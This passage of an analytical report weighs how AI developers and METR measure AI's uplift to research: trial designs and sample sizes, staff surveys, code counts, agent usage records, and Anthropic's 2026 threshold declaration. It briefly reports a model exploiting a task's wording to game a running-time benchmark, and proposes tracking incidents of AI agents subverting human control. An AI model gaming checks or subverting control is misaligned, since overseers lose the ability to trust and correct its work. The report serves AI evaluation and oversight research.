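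An uplift trial could run until participants finish their research. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) gave each of 43 researchers three months to turn an assigned idea into a four-page paper, and 58 expert reviewers scored the results without knowing whether a person or a model had come up with the idea. The study compared sources of ideas rather than measuring uplift, but it shows how much work a blind comparison of complete projects takes. At an AI company, the model would probably be out of date before such a trial ended. METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and its successor, Mythos 5.2, came out only ten weeks apart.

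Short sessions avoid this problem but leave out most of what makes research difficult. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute session in which 12 researchers all worked on tasks with AI. Without a comparison group, the organisers could not separate the effects of AI from those of time pressure or unclear roles, and nobody independently scored the quality of the work. Even a short trial can produce results too late. *Lessons from an AI-Sprint* reports a three-day experiment in which 22 early-career researchers improved manuscripts with or without AI. By the time it was published, newer models had overtaken the ones they used.

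Qualified participants are scarce as well. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses 16 uplift studies with a median of 110 participants, so such studies can recruit enough people. But one researcher interviewed for the paper had to study law students because practising lawyers cost too much. The people who can improve a leading company's training methods are rarer than lawyers, and the company can least spare them in the weeks before a release.

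Secrecy limits who can take part and who can check the result. A developer may not want outsiders to use an unreleased model, and may be even less willing to show them its training code. It can use its own staff instead, but outsiders then have to trust its account. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Another interviewee complained that developers often don't state in their model reports whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

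Finally, a company's researchers may already be using the model when the trial starts, which can weaken the comparison. In Anthropic's social science trial, many people in the control group used AI anyway. For cleaning data, 34% of those with free access used AI, compared with 25% of the control group. If AI doubled the speed of everyone who used it, the two groups' average speeds would be 1.34 and 1.25 times the speed without AI, a difference of only 7%. To avoid this, a developer has to choose its comparison group before it makes the model available to staff, which may be months before the public release.

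### How many tasks a trial needs

The number of tasks a trial needs depends on how much completion times vary. If the natural logarithm of completion time has a standard deviation of 0.8, about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. When a typical task takes eight hours, that range is 3.6 to 18 hours.

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real uplift of *u* (this chance is the trial's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model has no effect. The number of tasks it needs in each group is

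tasks per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / (log *u*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a doubling, log *u* is 0.69 and the formula gives 21 tasks per group. For a 20% speedup, log *u* is 0.18 and it gives about 300.

The table assumes eight hours per task in both groups, which slightly overstates the cost because tasks done with the better model take less time. The lower rate, $150 an hour, is what METR paid developers in its first trial. The higher rate, $500, is an assumption, equivalent to a researcher who costs a company $1 million a year.

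| Uplift to detect | Tasks per group | Researcher-days in total | Cost at $150 an hour | Cost at $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 42 | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| 1.5 | 62 | 124 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| 1.2 | About 300 | About 600 | $720,000 | $2.4 million |

These numbers may be too high. If the tasks in METR's first trial were independent, its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 after the correction for predicted times. With that standard deviation, 21 tasks would fall to 12 and 300 to about 170.

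A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independent tasks. On that assumption, five researchers could complete the smallest trial in the table in ten working days. But several tasks from one person add less information than the same number from different people, because a fast researcher is fast on all of them. If each person works with only one of the models, the number of tasks has to grow by a factor of

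1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the share of the variation in log time that comes from differences between people. With ten tasks each and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so one person's ten tasks are worth fewer than three independent ones. Detecting a doubling then takes 16 people and 160 researcher-days. Detecting a 20% speedup takes about 224 people.

The developer can improve the trial by having each person do some tasks with each model, since a person's general speed then affects the results for both models equally. But people also differ in how much they gain from a model, and more tasks per person won't average that out. Suppose individual uplifts typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. To detect an average speedup of 20% among researchers of this kind, the trial needs at least 38 people, however many tasks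 each does, while three people could be enough to detect a doubling of average speed.

Detecting a doubling is also easier than showing that a model has crossed a threshold of 2, because detection only requires ruling out the possibility of no effect. If a trial with 21 independent tasks per group measured an uplift of exactly 2, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.2 to 3.2. With 300 tasks per group, it would run from about 1.8 to 2.3. A developer whose model's uplift is near the threshold therefore needs something like the larger trial, even though the effect is big.

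### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR tested a cheaper design in a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, which it published on 30 November 2026. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run as fast as possible.

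METR then compared how quickly the two groups made progress. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached after 8 hours. Dividing 8 by 4.4 gives an uplift of 1.8.

The design avoids several of the obstacles above. Nobody has to work without AI, and participants can't hold back particular tasks. There is only one task, so difficulty doesn't vary. Each participant works for about one working day, so an evaluator with enough participants could fit the trial into a ten-day window. The result is a running time, which a computer can measure.

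The 1.8 figure depends on when the group using Opus 4.6 stopped improving. Suppose they made their last improvement in the fifth hour. They would have reached their final result in five hours, compared with 4.4 for the other group, and the uplift would be only 1.1. If they were still improving steadily at the end, 1.8 is a fair summary. Evaluators who use this design should therefore report the ratio at several levels of performance, not only at the last one.

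Saving time is also different from getting a better result. People using Fable 5 had 3.6 hours left after they matched the other group's result, but if they had already found the easy improvements, they might have made the script only slightly faster in that time. For a threshold about the pace of research, any further improvement may matter more than the time saved.

Running times are easy to measure but easy to game. The forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which models worked alone to shorten the training time of a small image classifier. Fable 5 got the best result but also exploited the wording of the task. A participant who trusts the model might submit such a shortcut without noticing it. Someone should therefore check that each script still does its original job, ideally without knowing which model helped write it.

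To interpret the 1.8, an evaluator also needs to know how well each model does on the same script without a person. If Fable 5 alone did as well as the people using it, the trial mostly measured the difference between two models, and the participants' skill hardly mattered. If it did much worse alone, the participants contributed to the result, which could change with different people.

The trial's main limitation is that it used only one task. Adding participants would make the figure for this script more precise, but it would not show how much models speed up choosing an experiment or interpreting an unclear result. Models are especially good at work with a clear score, so the uplift across all of a laboratory's work is probably lower than 1.8. The pilot also compared models that were already public, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 by the time METR published it. The pilot is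 evidence that the method can work, but it does not show that anyone has yet used the method to decide on a release.

### What other designs could add

| Design | What it can show about a threshold | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| New model against the previous one | How much the latest model adds | Total uplift since a fixed date, unless earlier trials measured the rest |
| Team against model alone | Whether people still improve the result, which matters for an autonomy threshold | Uplift, unless some people also work without the model |
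| Staggered access inside a company | Average uplift on the staff's real work | Small gains, or gains that take months to appear |
| Outside experts as stand-ins | Large gains on set tasks | Uplift on the company's own code and data |

Comparing a new model with the previous one can take a larger trial than detecting a doubling in speed, because the difference between the two models may be smaller. Suppose earlier trials found that the previous model made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were at the threshold's baseline date. The new model needs to add only a factor of 1.33 for the total speedup to reach 2. A trial with 21 tasks per group, large enough to detect a doubling, would miss an effect of that size about four times out of five. A developer that runs the same small trial for every release could therefore cross its threshold without ever getting a statistically significant result.

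Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, a model alone, and people working with the model on the same AI research tasks. They rate the comparison's feasibility as moderate, mainly because skilled participants are expensive. If a developer already has results from people working alone, adding the model-alone condition costs little more than the computing.

If the people in the team mainly review the model's work and the team does better than the model alone, human review is still catching errors. The comparison provides no evidence about review if people and the model each do separate parts, so organisers should set the rules for working together in advance.

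Chan and colleagues also point out that either result could embarrass a developer. A large advantage for teams over models alone would undermine the marketing of autonomous agents, while if models alone do better, the public may worry about unemployment or loss of control. Developers should therefore agree, before the result is known, that an outside evaluator can publish the comparison.

**Staggered access.** One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered gradual roll-outs an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give everyone a new system at once. A developer could choose at random which teams get the model first and compare them with those still waiting. This would let it study the right people on their real work without recruiting anyone.

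A company with 400 researchers in 40 teams of ten could give half the teams the new model four weeks before the rest. It should randomise whole teams because colleagues share code and advice, but this makes a speedup harder to detect, since members of a team tend to have similar results. If the measure of each person's output varies as much as the completion times above, and a tenth of that variation comes from differences between teams, the company would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a speedup of about 1.4 or more. It could easily detect a gain as large as the one in METR's pilot, but it could miss the smaller gain from one release to the next.

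If the model makes people 1.4 times as fast, withholding it from 200 researchers for four weeks also loses the company about 320 researcher-weeks of work at the old pace, or more than six researcher-years. That is about 1,600 researcher-days, compared with 42 for the smallest trial in the first table. The delay loses nothing extra if a shortage of compute would have forced half the staff to wait anyway. The trial's result will also probably underestimate the later speedup, because people are still learning to use the model in their first four weeks.

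METR has already had 61 outside experts attempt its RE-Bench tasks, more than the 42 that a trial needs to detect a doubling if each person does one task. Before a release, it is difficult to give that many outsiders access to a secret model.

Stand-ins also need practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, draws on interviews about uplift studies. Many interviewees had found that participants used the AI less than organisers expected, and most thought that participants in safety tests should have training or previous experience. Training would take up part of a ten-day window, so organisers should train participants beforehand with an earlier model.

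Missing expertise is harder to make up for. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 consultants at BCG. Those given ChatGPT and training in how to use it for data science tasks outside their skills scored higher than the control group but lower than BCG's data scientists. A trial with less expert stand-ins therefore can't measure how well a laboratory's researchers would do with the same model.

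Even outside experts lack the developer's internal tools and its staff's knowledge of the code, so the developer should give the same tasks to some of its own staff about once a year to see how much the results differ.

### What is feasible, for whom and at what cost

A large developer could assign 20 researchers to a trial for ten working days. Each would do ten eight-hour tasks drawn at random from recent work, half with the new model and half with the previous one. Unlike METR, the developer could make participation part of the job and wouldn't have to rely on volunteers. The trial would use 200 researcher-days, which would cost $800,000 at $500 an hour but is only about 0.1% of a year's work for a company with 1,000 researchers.

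Under the assumptions above, a measured uplift of 2 would have a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.7. If the threshold were an uplift of 2 over the previous model, the developer could conclude that the model was below it if the trial measured less than 1.5, and above it if the trial measured more than 2.7. A result between those values would be inconclusive. For a threshold measured from a fixed date, the developer would also have to include the uplift from earlier models, and its uncertainty would widen the inconclusive range.

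A company with 30 researchers can't reasonably take 20 of them off their work for two weeks. Its best option is a fixed-task trial in which about 42 outside experts each work for one day, which would cost roughly $50,000 plus recruitment and computing. An independent evaluator could run the same trial in ten working days if it had tested the task and trained the participants before it got access to the model. Either trial could detect a large gain on the chosen task, but neither could show that a model is below the threshold when its uplift might be close to it.

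Trials that use complete research projects are too slow and expensive to guide a release decision. Detecting a doubling of research speed would take 42 independent three-month projects, or 10.5 researcher-years and about $10 million of staff time, and the results would arrive after the next model was released. A developer could still run such a trial every year or two to check how well results from its one-day tasks predict gains on longer work.

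These trials are most useful before most staff get the model, because internal use is when research starts to speed up. A developer that sets an uplift threshold should therefore require a small trial at that point and specify in advance what it will do if the result's uncertainty interval includes the threshold.

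## Using staff surveys and internal records in place of trials

A developer with no trial results, or inconclusive ones, still has to decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. In practice, it asks its staff how much the model helps them, counts what they produce and looks at how they use agents. This evidence is quick and cheap to collect, but little of it measures autonomy or uplift directly.

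### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic began surveying its staff when its benchmarks could no longer show that a model was below its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work. It had previously checked that a model scored below set limits on research tasks, but in November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached those limits. Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model in Claude Code, and none believed it could do the researcher's job. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees and general impressions of the model's longer work.

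Heavy users of Opus 4.5 nonetheless reported large gains, with a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3. According to *Special edition* (Thompson, 2026), one Anthropic researcher reported a 700% gain with Opus 4.6, or eight times the earlier output. If that person was one of the 16 and the other 15 all reported a doubling, the mean would be 2.4 and the median still 2.

The two sets of answers are compatible. If a model does half of a job almost instantly, it doubles a person's speed, but it can't replace a junior researcher, who also has to do the other half. Anthropic expected Opus 4.5 to struggle with the other half, which includes investigating problems, working with colleagues and keeping to a goal for several weeks.

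Heavy users are good people to ask about replacement, since they have seen the model fail most often. They are less suitable for estimating uplift across the whole staff, because they probably gain more than their colleagues. The samples are also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 18 people at random, finding none who believed the model could do the job would be compatible with up to about 15% of the staff believing it.

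### METR's objections to the February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. The argument depended mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report didn't give enough evidence to establish it.

One of METR's main objections was that the lowest probability employees could give for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50% chance". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

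The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out. In the table with the most important question, it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR suggested using more neutral wording, surveying more people and reporting how long each person had used the model. It was especially sceptical that people could judge what better software might get out of a model they had barely used.

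Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose first answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the company pressed them to change their minds, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, this follow-up could correct only answers that were too high. If two of the other 11 employees had misread the question and answered too low, it would have missed the mistake. METR also objected that Anthropic had originally counted the one person who never answered directly as a "no".

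Even a perfect survey about whether AI could replace researchers would have missed AI speeding up research before full automation. METR gives the example of a laboratory where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the research direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields.

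METR accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without any credible report that it was automating a whole field. Evidence from public use comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. METR suggested indicators that could give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time and spending on inputs to AI research.

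### How far to discount self-reported gains

In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR asked about value because it expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value, but it suspects that many people think about speed even when asked about value.

Anthropic's staff have reported a higher figure than METR's respondents. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which is close to asking about uplift on old tasks. It expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The poll and METR's survey covered different people, tools and questions, so the gap between their results doesn't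 show that either group was wrong.

METR's first trial roughly shows how large the error in such reports can be. Developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce the fourfold gain at Anthropic to 2.7, and the range in METR's survey to between 0.9 and 1.3. People who have used agents for a year may judge them better than those 16 developers did, so this adjustment is a way to test how fragile a conclusion is, not a routine correction. A self-reported uplift of 2.5 would fall to 1.7, so it can't show that a model has crossed a threshold of 2. A self-reported median of 1.3 among heavy users would be fairly good evidence that the model is below that threshold.

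By November 2026 the self-reports had grown much larger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff of an uplift of about 12 times. Cotra compares them with the uplift needed to explain METR's finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. AI doesn't speed up the growth of training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the uplift to labour has to be the square of that, four to nine times. Sustaining the pace gets harder each month as researchers use up the easier ideas, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

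The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra considers substantially higher or lower values plausible. The formula for a team's speedup also implies that a 12-fold speedup would require AI to do at least 92% of the work, even if it did that share instantly. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work. For the figure of 12 to be right, AI must now lead much more of the work or greatly speed up nearly everything that people still lead.

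### Eight times as much code

Counting code avoids relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in code merged per engineer, but gives the baseline as 2024 in one part of its article and 2021–2025 in another. The difference matters a little because output per engineer stayed flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb, so including 2025 raises the baseline and makes an eightfold increase harder to reach. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

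Kwa's analysis shows how much smaller the gain in research could be. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning and reading results, and AI speeds up only the code. A standard economic model then gives

research output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

If the amount of code grows eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. With Redwood Research's constants, that increase would make overall AI progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

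The formula assumes people keep spending half their time on code. Kwa also tried a more general model in which they shift their time towards whatever helps most. That model gives nearly the same uplift, because several quite different situations would produce the same eightfold increase in code.

| Speed of coding, compared with before | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 23 times | 17% | 2.8 |
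| 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 5 times | 80% | 2.9 |

If coding is 23 times as fast, researchers spend most of their time on other bottlenecks. If it is only 5 times as fast, they must have moved most of their time into coding to produce so much. These results assume that researchers divide their time well, which they may not do if coding with AI is more fun than planning an experiment.

A bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines to do the same work and that about half of the code might have very little value. The real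 increase would then be about 2.7-fold and the uplift 1.6.

Wordiness probably doesn't explain most of the recent growth. Kwa notes that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times one quarter later. AI was already writing most of the code by then, and Kwa saw no sign that the newer model was much wordier. Kwa's central guess is an uplift of about 2.5, but given the plausible corrections, it is uncertain whether Anthropic had passed 2.

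A laboratory could narrow the range with data it already has. It could have a model delete every line the program doesn't need from samples of old and new code, then compare how much shorter each sample gets. It could also record what share of their time researchers now spend coding, to show which row of the table applies.

The share of code that AI writes is a much poorer guide to uplift. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce very low-value code. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is therefore compatible with almost any uplift.

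### What OpenAI's usage records measure

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how long agents run rather than how much they produce. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this amounts to 24.8 hours of agent activity for every eight hours of human work. The figure includes agents that other agents start, and an agent that is stuck for six hours adds six hours. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to 1.55, even though researchers would get their results sooner.

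Spending has similar problems as a measure of productivity. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending stayed at around $150 from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Researchers are unlikely to have become four times as productive in those weeks. In October the median was $2,400 a day at customer prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and average runtime was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. Spending had quadrupled again since August while runtime had not quite doubled, so the two don't measure the same thing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest spending at $23,000 a day.

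Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimated in November that agents working without human intervention finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are evidence about autonomy in real research, which few benchmarks provide.

However, the rates cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. If they delegate 30% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents finish about 14% of all such tasks alone. The rate can also rise because people get better at choosing what to delegate, or because the mix of tasks changes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored a training run, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the software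 that runs finished models. If monitoring made up 40% of the tasks and writing this software made up the rest, the overall rate would be 47%. If monitoring grew to 60%, the same model would have a rate of 57%. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so a developer should report each type of task separately or apply the new success rates to the old mix.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October rate of 35% on tasks shorter than a day is consistent with the announcement, because "under human direction" allows for people stepping in. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what the system can do alone.

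OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If the alternative was no agents at all, a team of ten would accept shrinking to six, so each person with agents would be worth at least 1.67 people without them. This figure measures uplift as extra people working in parallel, and the equivalent serial speedup would be lower. The 40% median is just short of the threshold that Clymer and colleagues proposed, at which losing the agents would hurt more than losing half the staff. Nobody had to make the trade, but people may answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel.

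### Automation levels and what totals can hide

Of these records, Anthropic's measure of AI-led research under human supervision comes closest to an autonomy threshold. The company weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, as The Rundown AI notes, so having people independently rate a sample would be a useful check.

A simple scale of automation would distinguish work that people do alone, work in which AI assists, work that AI leads under supervision, and work that AI does alone. A laboratory can assign a level to each task, but a total across all tasks leaves out how the tasks fit together. For example, a hypothetical laboratory might have three lines of research, each with its work divided equally among five stages. The stages come from a classification by Epoch AI that OpenAI uses for its own records.

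| Line of research | Share of all work | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architectures | 60% | People | AI assists | AI leads | AI leads | AI assists |
| Training data | 35% | People | AI leads | AI leads | AI alone | AI leads |
| Faster training code | 5% | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone |

AI does 12% of this invented laboratory's work alone. Running experiments on training data accounts for 7 points, and the other 5 come from the third line, training code, where no person chooses the experiments or judges the results. Another laboratory could report the same 12% if AI ran some experiments alone in every line but people chose and checked all of them. If the faster code also speeds up the training of the next model, the work on training code could matter more than its 5% share suggests.

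The choice of weights can hide a line of research that AI runs alone. If a developer weights each task by the hours its staff now spend on it, that line has almost no weight, and the total barely changes when the last person leaves. If it weights each task by the hours people would need to do it by hand, the line counts fully, but so does all the low-value work that people would never have done without AI. The developer should therefore publish the highest level reached in each line alongside the total. Any line in which AI alone both decides what to do and judges the results deserves a closer look, however small it is.

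The other records contain the least information about the decision stage, which Anthropic has examined using old research sessions. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% in April 2026.

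Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages don't show that the model has better judgement than they do. The rise between models is more meaningful, because every model faced the same moments. A fairer comparison with the researchers would add moments when they chose well and check how often the model abandoned a good direction.

### Which records bear on which threshold

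Chan and colleagues propose that companies track a wider set of measures, including how researchers divide their time, the capital share of research spending, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. The time records are the most useful for measuring uplift, because they provide the share of work, *s*, in the formula for a team's speedup. They can also show early signs of automation, when people stop spending time on a stage of research that still gets done.

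The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to computing and equipment instead of people. It would approach 100% if AI replaced the staff, but it can rise for other reasons. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on compute has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute to run larger experiments, the share rises to 89%, even though AI has not taken over anyone's work. The figure would be easier to interpret if it separated the compute that agents use from the compute that their experiments use.

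Subversion incidents are mainly evidence about the risk of sabotage. The number of recorded incidents can also rise because the company runs more agents or monitors them better, so it should report incidents per agent-hour and the share of agent activity it checked.

| Record | Bears on | What a developer needs to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views on whether a model could replace a colleague | Autonomy | Answers in percentages, from people who know the model well |
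| Delegated tasks finished without help | Autonomy | The share of all work that people delegate, and results for each type of task |
| Automation levels | Autonomy | A level for each stage of each line of research |
| Self-reported gains | Uplift | A stated baseline, and a question about value |
| Researchers' time by activity | Uplift | Records from before the model arrived |
| Lines of code | Uplift, indirectly | Time records, and a correction for padding and low-value code |
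| Share of code written by AI | Neither | Evidence of what the code achieved |
| Agent runtime and spending | Neither | Evidence of what the agents achieved |
| Capital share of research spending | Neither on its own | Separate figures for agents and experiments |
| Subversion incidents | Neither | Total agent activity, and how much of it the company checked |

A company could skip most of these records by measuring how fast its models improve, but METR points out that this measure always lags, because an improvement shows only once a new model has it. By then, the researchers may have been working faster for months. Time records can show the change as it happens if the company starts keeping them before AI changes the work. A company that starts later has to rely on its researchers' memories of how they used to divide their time.

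## Reaching a decision from mixed evidence

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had test results, staff reports and an index of its models' capabilities that did not all support the same conclusion. Working alone, its models fell well short of its researchers, but staff reported large gains from using them, and the models were improving about twice as fast as before. Between August and November, the company went from stating that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research to declaring that its threshold had been met.

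### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before. Its models had scored too high on its best tests of set tasks for those tests to reveal the models' limits.

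To judge the pace of research, Anthropic relied on leading indicators, which are measures that change before a new model's scores do. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic concluded AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, although it thought AI had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

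Anthropic was less sure in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unredacted version of the report that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

On 1 September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained well below the level of its researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". But if the trend is already twice as fast as it used to be, a model that keeps up with it still contributes to the acceleration. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could approve every model and still cross a threshold for the pace of research.

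### METR's review of the report

In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is meant to trigger while the danger is still low.

METR mainly objected to how Anthropic had described its evidence. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than 2". If the error in that figure was about as large as in METR's own later estimate, there was nearly an even chance that the true value was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high lowers that chance somewhat, but the public wording still implied that the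 estimate was further below 2 than it was.

METR did not conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published its wider assessment of Anthropic on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined records of benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so its assessment depends on Anthropic's measurements of them.

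The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace | What the estimate allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | Nothing, since it is a single best fit |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Errors in each model's score |
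| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | A wider set of models |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising | The benchmarks and the redacted evidence |

The confidence interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and method. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about as well as the main one. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

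Including unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that one can no longer argue, as one could with public models alone, that capabilities jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and then grew at the old rate. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it. This is also a better date for a threshold than the public release, since a model can speed up research as soon as staff have it.

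Not everyone on METR's team agreed about the doubling, and attributing it to AI was even harder. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it thought AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, a figure it called subjective. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

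Readers cannot check METR's attribution because the redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

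### The November filing

In a securities filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Zinner traces how the wording changed over two weeks.

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
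- On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.
- On 10 November, it declared the threshold met because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It specified that it had not based this on what it had observed from current models.

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

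As Zinner points out, the verdicts of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. But the distinction also shows a weakness in assessing pace one model at a time. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected to the verdict on Mythos 5.2 because METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 only days before. A developer should assess the pace of progress across the whole company on a fixed schedule, and use system cards to report what each model can do.

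Anthropic's threshold allowed it to act on a forecast, and it did. Nobody outside the company can judge that forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material METR could not publish. A company has little reason to exaggerate when it declares a threshold met, but the same secrecy would make it hard to trust a claim to be below one.

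### What the verdict proves about uplift

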